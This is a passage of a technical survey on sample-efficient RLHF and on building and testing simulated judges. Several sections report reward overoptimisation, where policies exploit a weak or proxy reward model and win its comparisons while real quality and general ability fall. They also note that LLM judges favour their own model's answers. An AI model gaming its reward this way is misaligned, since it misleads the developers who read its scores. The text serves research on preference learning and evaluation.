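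Recordings of an expert can also produce comparisons without a judge. The training program paired each clip from the first 500 questions with a random clip of the expert and recorded the expert as the winner, which produced 1,000 extra labels. These automatic labels improved play in the three games that need the most exploration. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 ordinary labels, the lowest score among the nine games was higher, on a common scale, than the median score with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

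Both methods depend on how well the expert plays. In Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly, demonstrations made the policy worse. In Breakout, the expert never tunnelled behind the wall of bricks, which is the best way to score, and the automatic labels trained the reward model to give higher reward to the expert's weaker style.

Using data from other tasks can reduce the number of comparisons further. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, first trained a reward model on comparisons from ten robot-arm tasks. They looked for starting weights that could be adapted to any one of the ten with a few training steps on a few comparisons. On a new task, they reset the model to those weights whenever new answers arrived and retrained it on all the comparisons so far. Continuing from the latest weights gave worse results.

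With a scripted judge, the method solved all but one of six new tasks with a twentieth of the comparisons that an earlier method had used. The earlier method needed up to 50,000 for some tasks, a twentieth of which is 2,500. On the remaining task, pressing a button, the policy fell short of one trained on the true reward. The saving also leaves out the comparisons for the ten earlier tasks. A program can make those for free if the rewards for these tasks are known, but otherwise a developer would have to pay for them. The old and new tasks must also have the same robot and possible actions.

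### Collecting while the policy learns

Christiano and colleagues spread their comparisons over the whole training run but asked for them less often as it went on, halving the rate each time the number of steps doubled. Each doubling of training time therefore received about the same number of labels. The frequent early labels gave the reward model a good start, and the later ones kept it from learning only about early behaviour.

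Collecting comparisons in batches is a practical compromise when people are the judges. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that batches also let several people judge at once.

The largest reported reduction in comparisons from online collection comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. In place of people, they used a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The reward model scored both answers, and they then drew the winner at random, using the Bradley–Terry probability calculated from the scores. They measured success by the trained model's win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts.

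The researchers first varied only when the models were updated. Offline training took every answer from the starting policy. Periodic training built a new reward model and a new policy from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, using all the comparisons collected so far, and drew the next answers from the new policy. Online training adjusted both models after every 64 comparisons. Periodic and online training both did much better than offline training, and online training did not require repeatedly starting from scratch.

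Online training has a known weakness, which is that the policy often improves for a while and then collapses. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a very small change. For each answer in a pair, the reward model predicts the probability $p$ that it beats the other, and the program makes the answer more or less likely according to the signal

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

Without $\varepsilon$, an answer with a 70% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.2 and its opponent gets −0.2. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.05, the signals would be +0.25 and −0.15. The researchers call this small positive term an "affirmative nudge". The nudge probably works because making an answer less probable does not determine what the policy will write instead, so equal pushes up and down can drive the policy towards text that no judge has seen. Stopping early or training more slowly also avoided the collapse,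 but both gave worse policies.

The separate reward model mattered too. After each batch, the policy also trained on 64 further prompts, using pairs of its own answers that the reward model had ranked far apart, which required no labels. Updating the policy directly from comparisons, without a reward model, beat offline training but did much worse than the online method.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

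A language model can write many answers for the price of one human label, but developers often generate only a few answers to each prompt and have the judge compare one pair or every pair. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes generating more answers and using the labels on the pairs that matter most for the final policy, which may not be the pairs that most improve predictions of preferences.

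In an early method for choosing which pairs to ask about, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and asked judges to compare the pairs on which the three predictions varied most. If the models give one option in a pair a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, either answer from the judge will be evidence against at least one of them.

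This rule has had mixed results. In some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, it produced worse policies than random pairs did. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random pairs in Atari, and the extra models slowed training. But *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports that choosing pairs by disagreement reliably led to the best policies of all the selection rules tested in Lee and colleagues' robot benchmark, and adopts the rule for that reason. Three models give only a rough estimate of uncertainty. They may also disagree about a clip because it is strange, even if the policy will never do anything like it again.

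Later papers differ on which pairs are most useful. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about near-ties, which are also the most informative pairs under the Bradley–Terry model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that pairs with a large gap in quality work far better for training a policy.

In their experiment, 30 language models of different sizes each answered every prompt. An ensemble of reward models estimated each answer's score and how uncertain that score was, a selection rule picked two answers, and a language model judged them. The researchers then used the resulting pairs to train a policy with 8 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model in points out of 100, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy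 and taken from one benchmark for the reward model:

| How the two answers were chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that both seem likely to be best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| The largest gap that is still plausible | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| The best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
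| A small model's answer against a large model's | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparisons was worse than choosing at random for the policy and no better for the reward model. The large-gap rule produced better policies with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random selection did with 60,000. It saved far fewer labels for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection.

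The researchers' explanation is that a pair with a clear winner gives a cleaner training signal than a pair of similar answers. A policy trained directly on a near-tie learns to prefer one good answer to another that may be just as good. The rule that compared two strong answers did worse than random choice, so strong answers alone did not help.

The method in the last row of the table used no judge. It relied on the assumption that a model with 32 billion parameters writes better answers than one with 0.6 billion. The resulting policy had the largest average gain, but mostly because of one benchmark, and the advantage disappeared with two other training methods. Some of what the labels contributed in the other rows may therefore have been something developers already know, that large models write better than small ones.

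When all the answers come from a single policy, there may be few large gaps for the large-gap rule to select. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this case on four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The rule picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. It did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that models with extensive pretraining need only a little steering, which random pairs from the current policy already provide.

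Selecting pairs did help when training was unstable. On a harmlessness task, one small model trained on random pairs lost an average of 9.6 points on tests of general ability because some runs collapsed. It lost nothing when trained on selected pairs. The benefit was much smaller for the stronger models.

### A hundred opinions about each pair

Asghari and colleagues also drew every answer from the policy being trained, but they measured uncertainty much more carefully. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to the same large reward model, predicted the result of each comparison. They then collected a comparison for the pair whose predicted result varied most across the ensemble.

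Each member of the ensemble adds the output of a small, fixed random network to the output of a network trained on the comparisons. The random networks keep the members' predictions different on questions for which there is not yet enough data. The members share the large model, so together they increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

Choosing pairs with high variance is different from choosing near-ties. Suppose half of an ensemble's 100 members give A a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50% and the variance is 0.16. If all 100 members give A a 50% chance, the average is still 50% but the variance is zero. In the second case, the members all rate the answers as equally good, so another label would add little information. For a prompt about whether a passage was positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.",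 while the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

Online training with this pair selection needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. According to the researchers, earlier studies of such methods reported two- to fivefold reductions. Pair selection accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction, since online training with random pairs had already done much better than offline training. The result still contrasts with that of Oh and colleagues. Possible reasons include the larger ensemble, the separate reward model and the nudge, but no experiment has tested them one at a time.

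### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million online comparisons would match a billion offline ones. They fitted the win rate $w$ after $n$ comparisons with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $a$ is the number of comparisons at which the policy wins half the time, and $b$ sets how quickly its remaining losses shrink. Each method has its own fitted $a$ and $b$.

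If two methods have different values of $b$, the saving grows with the amount of data. Suppose $b$ is 0.2 for online training and 0.1 for offline training. Halving the share of losses then takes $2^{1/0.2} = 32$ times as many comparisons online and $2^{1/0.1} = 1{,}024$ times as many offline. Each halving therefore multiplies the saving by another 32. In general, setting the two win rates equal gives

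$$\frac{n_{\text{offline}}}{n_{\text{online}}} = \text{constant} \times n_{\text{online}}^{\,b_{\text{online}}/b_{\text{offline}}-1}$$

If the online and offline exponents were equal, the saving would stay constant. The paper does not report the fitted values, but a tenfold saving at 20,000 comparisons and a thousandfold saving at a million imply that the online exponent is about 2.2 times the offline one. The prediction is sensitive to this ratio. The saving at a million comparisons would be 500-fold at a ratio of 2.0 and about 3,500-fold at 2.5.

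Only the tenfold saving was measured directly. The data end at 200,000 comparisons, and the projection extends the online curve to 5 times that number and the offline curve to 5,000 times that number. Even at 200,000 online comparisons, the same arithmetic gives a saving of about 150-fold, which would take 30 million offline comparisons to check.

The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If offline training levels off at a lower win rate, it could not match the online policy with any number of comparisons. If online training levels off first, the saving will shrink. The thousandfold figure is a reasonable extrapolation from two fitted curves, but not a sound basis for a labelling budget.

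### Whether the saving would hold with people

The main limitation is that one reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, both labelled the training comparisons and scored the final test. Asghari and colleagues have therefore shown a tenfold reduction in comparisons only with that simulated judge, not with people.

They give a reason to expect the result to carry over to people. The simulated judge is much larger than the policy, so its choices follow patterns more complex than the policy's own network could represent. Human choices may be similarly complex, so a method that works with such a judge is more likely to work with people.

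This argument addresses complexity but not the other differences between the simulated judge and people. The simulated judge's random errors follow exactly the formula that the learner assumes, and it has one fixed set of preferences, whereas a group of raters has several. If the ensemble's predictions for a pair differ because people themselves disagree about it, one person's answer will provide much less information than the simulated judge's answer did.

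A learner that picks up a judge's preferences quickly will also pick up its mistakes quickly, and a test scored by the same judge will count those mistakes as successes. In an extreme case, Oh and colleagues used a deliberately weak reward model as the judge, and some policies won more than 90% of its comparisons while losing over 10 points on tests of general ability. Stronger judges caused less damage, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is a far stronger basis for a judge than that reward model, but the win rate alone isn't enough to tell how much of a gain is real.

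No replication with human raters appears to have been published by early December 2026. Running one from the paper alone would be difficult because the researchers chose to describe the main features of their algorithms without enough detail to reproduce them.

### Why the logarithmic law still holds

A tenfold saving is consistent with the square-root-logarithm law of Aouad and colleagues, which covers only pairs chosen in advance, without knowledge of the rewards. In online training, earlier labels change the policy that generates the next answers, so later comparisons are between better answers than the starting policy would produce.

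Choosing pairs as labels come in helps only because similar answers tend to have similar rewards. If rewards were independent, as the law also assumes, a learner could not use past labels to find better answers to compare, and the same limit would apply to online collection.

The two results also use different scales. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when a policy wins nearly all its comparisons, its score advantage is roughly the logarithm of 1 divided by its share of losses. On the fitted curve, this is

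$$\log 2 + b\,\log\frac{n}{a}$$

so the score itself still grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Online training with selected pairs makes the line steeper but leaves the growth logarithmic.

A developer who has to draw pairs at random can still improve the set of answers they come from. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a model write answers that branch like a tree, so that several share an opening and then diverge. Comparisons then link many answers through their shared text. The researchers proved that this can reduce uncertainty about rewards by a factor that grows as $\log n/\log\log n$. That expression is about 5 for 200,000 comparisons, but the actual reduction also depends on an unknown constant multiplier. On three language tasks, policies trained this way won an average of 65% of comparisons against the baselines.

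### Asking about chains and groups

A last way to save effort is to change the form of the question. Ranking several answers supplies many comparisons at once, but the judge has to keep all the answers in mind. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead ask the judge to compare two clips at a time, pairing each new clip with one the judge has already seen. If the judge prefers B to A and then C to B, the program adds the comparison "C beats A" without asking.

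If the judge compares each new clip with the previous one, each answer produces about 1.39 comparisons on average. The average approaches 2 if the judge compares each new clip with the best one so far. Either way, the judge also has less to watch, since 100 questions involve 101 clips instead of 200. Using the best clip so far worked best in simulated robot tasks, where it raised the average reward by 29% for movement and the success rate by 25% for handling objects. The researchers also report improvements with real human judges.

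The inferred comparisons are less useful than new answers. Inferring them reliably requires a perfectly consistent judge, and one wrong answer can make several of them wrong. If 10% of answers are wrong at random, 19% of the comparisons inferred from two answers rest on at least one mistake. A reward model that scores C above B and B above A already ranks C above A, so the inferred comparison can only reinforce that ranking.

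Judges can also save time by comparing whole groups of clips. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface that arranges clips of an agent's behaviour by similarity. The user selects two groups and says which is better. If the larger group has eight clips, the program turns the answer into eight pairwise comparisons, with every clip in at least one of them. Policies trained on every possible pair between the groups often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

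Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning tried both methods on a hopping robot, judging for 21 minutes with each. They produced 86.7% more comparisons with groups than with pairs, and their error rate was 10.8% with groups and 12.8% with pairs. The policies trained from group comparisons earned 61% more reward on average, but with only ten people this difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the group method more useful but also more tiring.

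In a simulation of six tasks with 400 questions per run, a simulated user that chose the groups freely led to 69% higher rewards than one that judged pairs, but it also produced 690 comparisons instead of 400. When the researchers gave each method the same number of comparisons, the difference was no longer significant. Groups chosen by the program did worse than ordinary pairs. The simulated user that chose freely also had an unrealistic advantage, because it could see the true rewards when deciding what to compare.

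Group questions reduce the time a person spends on each comparison more than they reduce the number of comparisons the reward model needs. They suit an expert whose time is expensive and who can take in many clips at a glance. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 clips per round and doubt that their interface would work for the much wider range of behaviour a language model produces.

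## Building a simulated judge for language tasks

Most language tasks have no built-in reward, so a simulated judge needs another source of preferences. This can be a network fitted to many people's choices, written instructions to a language model, or a record of one person's past decisions.

### A gold reward model

A gold reward model fitted to human comparisons can label any number of new pairs and gives the same answer every time. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, built an open version of the experiment that Gao and colleagues had run inside OpenAI. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from *AlpacaFarm*, which had trained it on human comparisons. Their proxy models were much smaller, from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to imitate the gap between people's preferences and what a reward model can capture.

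The drawback is that the gold model's mistakes count as correct by definition. If the original raters fell for a confident tone, the gold model scores it higher and the experiment counts it as quality. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study. A policy can also go wrong because the labels differ from what people intend, which an experiment with a gold model cannot show. They add that reward models may resemble one another, in which case the results might not transfer to people. Their gold model and proxies all started from GPT-3 models.

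The experimenter also needs a rule for turning two scores into a label. One option is to always pick the higher score. Another is to draw the winner at random from the Bradley–Terry probability, so that the lower-scoring answer wins mostly in close pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the second rule. Each annotator is perfectly consistent but adds a personal bias to each answer's true score, and the difference between an annotator's biases for two answers follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, a randomly drawn label represents the choice of a randomly selected annotator.

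A third rule picks the answer with the higher score and then flips a fixed share of the labels. This is more like a single judge whose attention lapses, since the error rate is the same whether the judge compares a good answer with gibberish or with another good answer.

Gao and colleagues tried drawing labels at random, got noisier results and went back to always picking the higher-scoring answer. That is reasonable for isolating one effect. Random draws are closer to how a crowd of people labels, but only if the scores have a realistic scale. Doubling every score keeps the answers in the same order, but for two answers that were 1 point apart, the share of labels favoring the lower-scoring one falls from 27% to 12%.

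### From one prompt to thirteen judges

A researcher can change a prompted judge's preferences by editing a paragraph of its prompt. Dubois and colleagues started with a single GPT-4 prompt. They sent five pairs of outputs at a time, so the worked examples didn't have to be repeated for each pair, and set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the answers nearly deterministic.

They then built a pool of 13 judges to imitate the variety among human annotators. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. The prompts differed in their format, their examples and the number of pairs per request. Two of the GPT-4 prompts asked the judge to prefer long or short answers. All 13 judges ran at a temperature of 1, so a judge could give different answers to the same question. Most of the variation in the pool came from the underlying model, and much less from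 the wording of the prompt.

ChatGPT often replied that neither answer was better, even when told to choose, so the researchers made words such as "Neither" less likely and asked for a short explanation followed by a true-or-false field. They also randomised the order of the two answers, because the simulated judges tended to favour the first.

For comparison, the researchers paid crowdworkers $3,000 to label 10,000 pairs. They tested 34 people on 25 questions and kept the 16 who agreed with them most. Later they dropped one more, whose answers matched GPT-4's only about half the time. This is normal quality control, but it also removed the person the simulation matched worst.

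Human evaluation of a single policy on the 805 test instructions cost 242 dollars, while the pool could do it for about 10 dollars. The pool's training labels cost half as much as its evaluation labels because the researchers added noise by replacing half of them with coin tosses, which needed no paid request. Half of the tosses matched the answer the pool would have given, so a quarter of the training labels ended up flipped.

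### Why the labels were flipped

Dubois and colleagues measured how often a single answer departs from the majority of other answers to the same question, for people and for each kind of simulated judge. They also checked whether the quality of a policy eventually fell as optimisation continued:

| Source of the labels | Answers that depart from the majority | Overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | Yes |
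| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | No |
| 13 judges | 26% | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt, a quarter of labels flipped | Not reported | Apparently, but weaker |
| 13 judges, a quarter of labels flipped | 43% | Yes |

Flipping some labels produced overoptimisation, but varying the judges alone did not. Without flipped labels, the win rate kept rising as the best answer was picked from a larger set. The consistent GPT-4 judge also rated best-of-1,024 sampling much higher than reinforcement learning, whereas reinforcement learning did better when humans provided both the labels and the evaluation. A researcher who relied on that judge would have chosen the wrong method and the wrong stopping point.

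The problem would not have shown up in the judges' agreement with people. The best single GPT-4 prompt matched the majority of three human annotators 68% of the time, the pool 65% and another person 66%. Flipping a quarter of the pool's answers would lower its agreement to about 58%. The pool with flipped answers, which best reproduced the behaviour of human labels, was therefore the worst of the three simulated judges by the usual test of accuracy.

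The flips are less well founded than the table suggests. The researchers tried rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest at which overoptimisation appeared. The simulation therefore reproduces overoptimisation partly because the rate was chosen to produce it. People's inconsistency, at 35%, lies about halfway between that of the pool with flips and that of the pool without them, so a lower rate would have matched it better. The extra noise may stand in for some other feature of human labels, such as errors that many people share.

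A judge without label noise can reveal overoptimisation in one set-up and hide it in another. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall even though their labels contained no errors. Most of their proxies were far smaller than the gold model, and they sampled up to 60,000 answers. In *AlpacaFarm*, where the noiseless judge hid overoptimisation, the reward model had 7 billion parameters and best-of-n sampling normally stopped at 1,024 answers.

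### Choosing a noise rate

Researchers often set the flip rate from the rate at which annotators disagree, but the two are different quantities. If two annotators each make independent mistakes at a rate $f$, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

$$\text{disagreement} = 2f(1-f)$$

Two annotators who each err independently 25% of the time would disagree on 37.5% of comparisons, and a disagreement rate of 25% implies an error rate of only about 15%. Coste and colleagues cite agreement between annotators of 60% to 75%, which corresponds to error rates of about 28% to 15%. The 25% error rate they chose is near the top of that range.

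Label noise also varies widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used software that flags suspicious labels and estimated noise at 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a collection based on Reddit votes. Labels with 48% noise would carry almost no information, so the SHP figure may partly reflect preferences that the software could not predict. Even so, no single flip rate can represent all three datasets. The paper also argues that the chance of an error depends on the item, which favours rules that put most mistakes in close pairs.

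The choice matters because noise can change which methods look good. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same labels, starting from different random seeds, and combined their scores in several ways. In best-of-n sampling, choosing answers by the average score led to overoptimisation when a quarter of the labels were wrong, but not when the labels were clean. Using the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed, avoided overoptimisation in both cases. Combining models improved on using just one by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. But noise does not always change the ranking. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), mislabelling 15% of the data lowered every method's gold score, and the paper's proposed method stayed ahead.

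Reward-model accuracy is a poor guide to whether label noise matters. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) finds that flipping a moderate share of labels barely changes a reward model's accuracy but does change how confident its predictions are. An experimenter who looks only at accuracy could decide that noise is harmless, leave it out of the simulated judge, and miss its effect on the policy. It is safer to run the experiment with clean labels and again with at least one plausible error rate, and to report both results.

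### What the correlation of 0.98 rests on

The main test of *AlpacaFarm* was whether simulated and human labels would rank training methods in the same order. Dubois and colleagues trained and evaluated methods with simulated judges, then trained and evaluated them again with people. For four existing models that they had not trained, only the evaluation differed. The table shows how often each system's answers beat those of Davinci003:

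| System | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (existing model) | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT (existing model) | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Training on best-of-n winners | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitation, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Imitation, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Imitating the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |
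| Davinci001 (existing model) | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B (existing model) | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The two orderings have a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean the same order. They differ in two places. People preferred the model that had imitated 10,000 examples to the one that had imitated 52,000, while the simulated judges ranked them the other way around. People also ranked the reinforcement-learning policy just above ChatGPT, but the simulated judges put ChatGPT almost 15 points ahead.

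The researchers consider neither mismatch a major mistake. But a rank correlation understates the second mismatch, because it counts a swap between neighbours as one place however large the gap between them. Four of the 13 judges ran on ChatGPT, and the researchers noticed that simulated judges tend to favour answers from their own model.

The correlation is also based on very few methods. Systems that differ as much in quality as GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA are easy to rank, and without the four existing models the correlation is 0.94 across six systems. Two of those six learned only from examples, so only four used comparisons. The simulation ranked those four in the same order as the human results, but a random ordering would do so 1 time in 24. Three other methods have no human result, two of them because they had done badly during development.

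The ranking of methods transferred from simulated to human labels better than their settings did. The best KL penalty was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, because the reward models' scores had different scales. *AlpacaFarm* therefore gives fair evidence that simulated labels can be used to distinguish strong methods from weak ones on simple instructions, but little reason to reuse settings tuned on those labels when training with human labels.

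### Imitating one person

The simulated judges in the *AlpacaFarm* pool vary, but none represents a particular person. That is enough for questions about an average crowd. Studies of personalised reward models, or of whose views an evaluation leaves out, need judges that differ in the way real people do. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) cites work that adjusts the sampling temperature until a model's answers disagree about as much as annotators do. This can match the amount of disagreement, but it cannot predict which person would disagree about what.

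A model can be prompted with a short profile of a person, such as their age and occupation, but this is often too little information to predict which of two answers they would choose. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead gave the model examples of the person's own decisions. To collect them, 32 trained annotators were asked for 4,200 judgements of answers in HH-RLHF, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, with "neutral" as a valid choice. The interface recorded what they clicked and when. Afterwards, the annotators watched a replay of their session and explained their reasoning aloud.

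For each annotator, the researchers set aside 60 judgements for testing and drew one to eight examples from the other 40. The language model first predicted whether the person would have a preference and, if so, which answer they would prefer. The table shows how often the final prediction was right, averaged over four models and, where the model saw examples, over different numbers of them. Random guessing would score 33%.

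| What the judge received | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Choices and click records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Choices and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Averaged over all four kinds of example, accuracy rose by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness. The best consistent set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight choices and the reasons for them, gained 9.9 points for harmlessness and 5.8 for helpfulness. Spoken reasons took about five times as long to collect as click records, but they raised accuracy, while click records usually lowered it. Examples from the person being simulated also worked better than examples from someone else, by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness, so the judge did learn something specific to that person.

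On average, however, the method did not significantly beat a rule that always predicts each person's most frequent answer. On items where a person disagreed with the majority, it was right about 36% of the time, barely better than random guessing. He and colleagues found that people who often answered "neutral" or departed from the consensus were the hardest to imitate. These are also the people for whom a general judge is least adequate. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. It is unclear how much improvement is possible, because the researchers did not ask anyone to judge the same items twice.

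### Simulated annotators with adjustable reliability

An experimenter can adjust one number in a simulated annotator to see how a result would change if the annotators were more careful or more careless. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *DxHF* to test an interface that splits two long answers into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar ones. A language model scored the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. The simulated annotator chose between them using the Bradley–Terry formula, with the score difference multiplied by a reliability number $\beta$ like the one Lee and colleagues gave their scripted robot judges. If A scores 0.2 more than B, the annotator picks A 55% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 88% of the time at $\beta = 10$.

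On 50 pairs from HH-RLHF, the version with faded and linked claims was the most accurate at every $\beta$. Below $\beta = 2$, every version that split the answers into claims was more accurate than direct comparison. Shi and colleagues concluded that the interface would help uncertain annotators most.

Part of this advantage may come from the formula. The researchers describe the score of a split answer as an average over its claims, but their equation adds the claims' scores. If five claims each favour A by 0.2, the total gap is 1, and an annotator with $\beta = 1$ picks A 73% of the time, compared with 55% if the scores were averaged. Splitting the text would then make the simulated annotator pick the higher-scoring answer more often, even if the text became no easier to understand.

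The researchers then tested the interface with 160 people, whose agreement with the dataset's labels rose from 61.6% to 66.3%. Among those who were not fully certain of their answers, agreement rose by 6.4 points. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average. The simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change, but the human study used only ten pairs, and the labels treated as correct came from a dataset with a high estimated noise rate.

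### Language models that judge robots

Prompted judges can also replace the script in control tasks, which removes the need for a known reward. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, turned clips of a simulated robot arm into lists of coordinates and asked GPT-4o-mini which clip came closer to the goal. On a button-pressing task, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the scripted judge only 58% of the time, and the policy stayed poor. Early in training, both clips usually show failures, and it is hard to tell whether missing the button to the left is better than missing it from above. The scripted judge avoids this problem by adding up rewards that a person wouldn't see.

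Two changes helped. First, the program asked about every pair twice, swapping the order of the clips, and discarded the pair if the answers conflicted. This removed more than a third of the pairs and raised agreement to 65%. Treating the conflicting pairs as ties worked less well. Second, the program asked the language model to write an imaginary sequence of coordinates that would reach the goal, and recorded it as better than the preferred real clip. The imaginary movement did not have to be physically possible, because only the reward model learned from it. Agreement on the real pairs rose to 72%, partly because the improving policy produced clips that were easier to tell apart. Across eight tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as those trained with the script, and sometimes better.

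In *PrefCLM*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write scoring programs instead of judging each pair of clips. The programs can then label any number of clips without further queries to the models, and they can score a whole movement, including its smoothness. The researchers combined the programs' scores using a rule that accounts for how strongly each program favours a clip. If two programs favour clip A by 55 to 45 and a third favours clip B by 90 to 10, the combined score favours B, even though a majority vote would pick A.

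This rule worked better than majority voting in the two test tasks. Performance improved as the number of programs grew from one to three to ten, but hardly changed at 20. Policies trained this way roughly matched those trained with scripted judges on most tasks. On one running task they earned less of the official reward but moved more naturally, running on two legs while the policy trained with the script hopped on its back leg. Because a script can itself be a poor guide to what people want, agreement with it is an imperfect measure of this kind of judge.

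### What a paper should report about its judge

A reader can assess a simulated judge only if the paper describes it in enough detail to rebuild it. For a prompted judge, the paper should give the exact model version and date, the full prompt with its examples, the temperature, the treatment of answer order and ties, and the share of pairs discarded. The date matters because providers update their models, so the same prompt may give different answers a few months later. For a gold reward model, the paper should describe the human data behind it, its accuracy on human choices it was not trained on, and whether the proxies started from the same base model.

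The paper should also report how scores became labels, how much noise the researchers added and how they chose the amount. If they tuned the noise until a familiar effect appeared, that effect is no longer evidence for the simulation. The paper should include results with clean labels alongside the noisy ones, and state whether the same judge both trained and evaluated the policies.

A simulated judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how much people agree with each other on the same items. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) collected three batches of human annotations for the same 165 tasks, each from a different group of people, and used the agreement between batches as the ceiling for its simulated users. Having three batches also made it possible to check whether a finding depended on one group of annotators. Three people per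 task is too few to measure disagreement about any single task, as the paper acknowledges, but it is enough to estimate the average across tasks.

A judge that imitates individuals should also be compared with simple rules, such as always predicting the person's most common answer. A paper that reports a correlation between simulated and human rankings should list the win rates and margins of error for every method, including any that the researchers dropped before the human test.

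## Testing a simulated judge against people

Others can rebuild a simulated judge from a full description, but testing whether it predicts what people choose requires human answers. The experimenter collects those answers, measures how consistent they are, compares the judge with that level of consistency and looks for systematic biases. The last check depends on whether the experiment is about single people, groups or the ranking of whole systems.

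### Collecting the human answers

The test pairs should resemble those the judge will see in the experiment, because agreement depends heavily on how different the two outputs are. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare answers from six language models. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. In an experiment that compares successive versions of one policy, most pairs will be close, so a test on unequal models would overstate the judge's agreement with people. The test also needs outputs from late in training, which a small pilot run can supply, because by then the policy may write in ways that were rare at the start.

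People should answer before they see the judge's choice. When labellers disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its verdict. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own answer in 34%. Some may have noticed a real mistake of their own, but a revised answer is no longer an independent check on the judge.

If the judge and people agree on a share $a$ of the pairs, the number of comparisons needed to measure that share to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, is about

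$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times a(1-a)}{m^2}$$

For 80% agreement and a margin of 3 points, this gives about 680 comparisons. A margin of 5 points needs about 250. The formula treats every comparison as independent, but the judge may predict some people better than others. If each person answers ten pairs and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the number rises by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$, to about 1,300. So it is better to have many people answer a few pairs each than to have a few people answer many.

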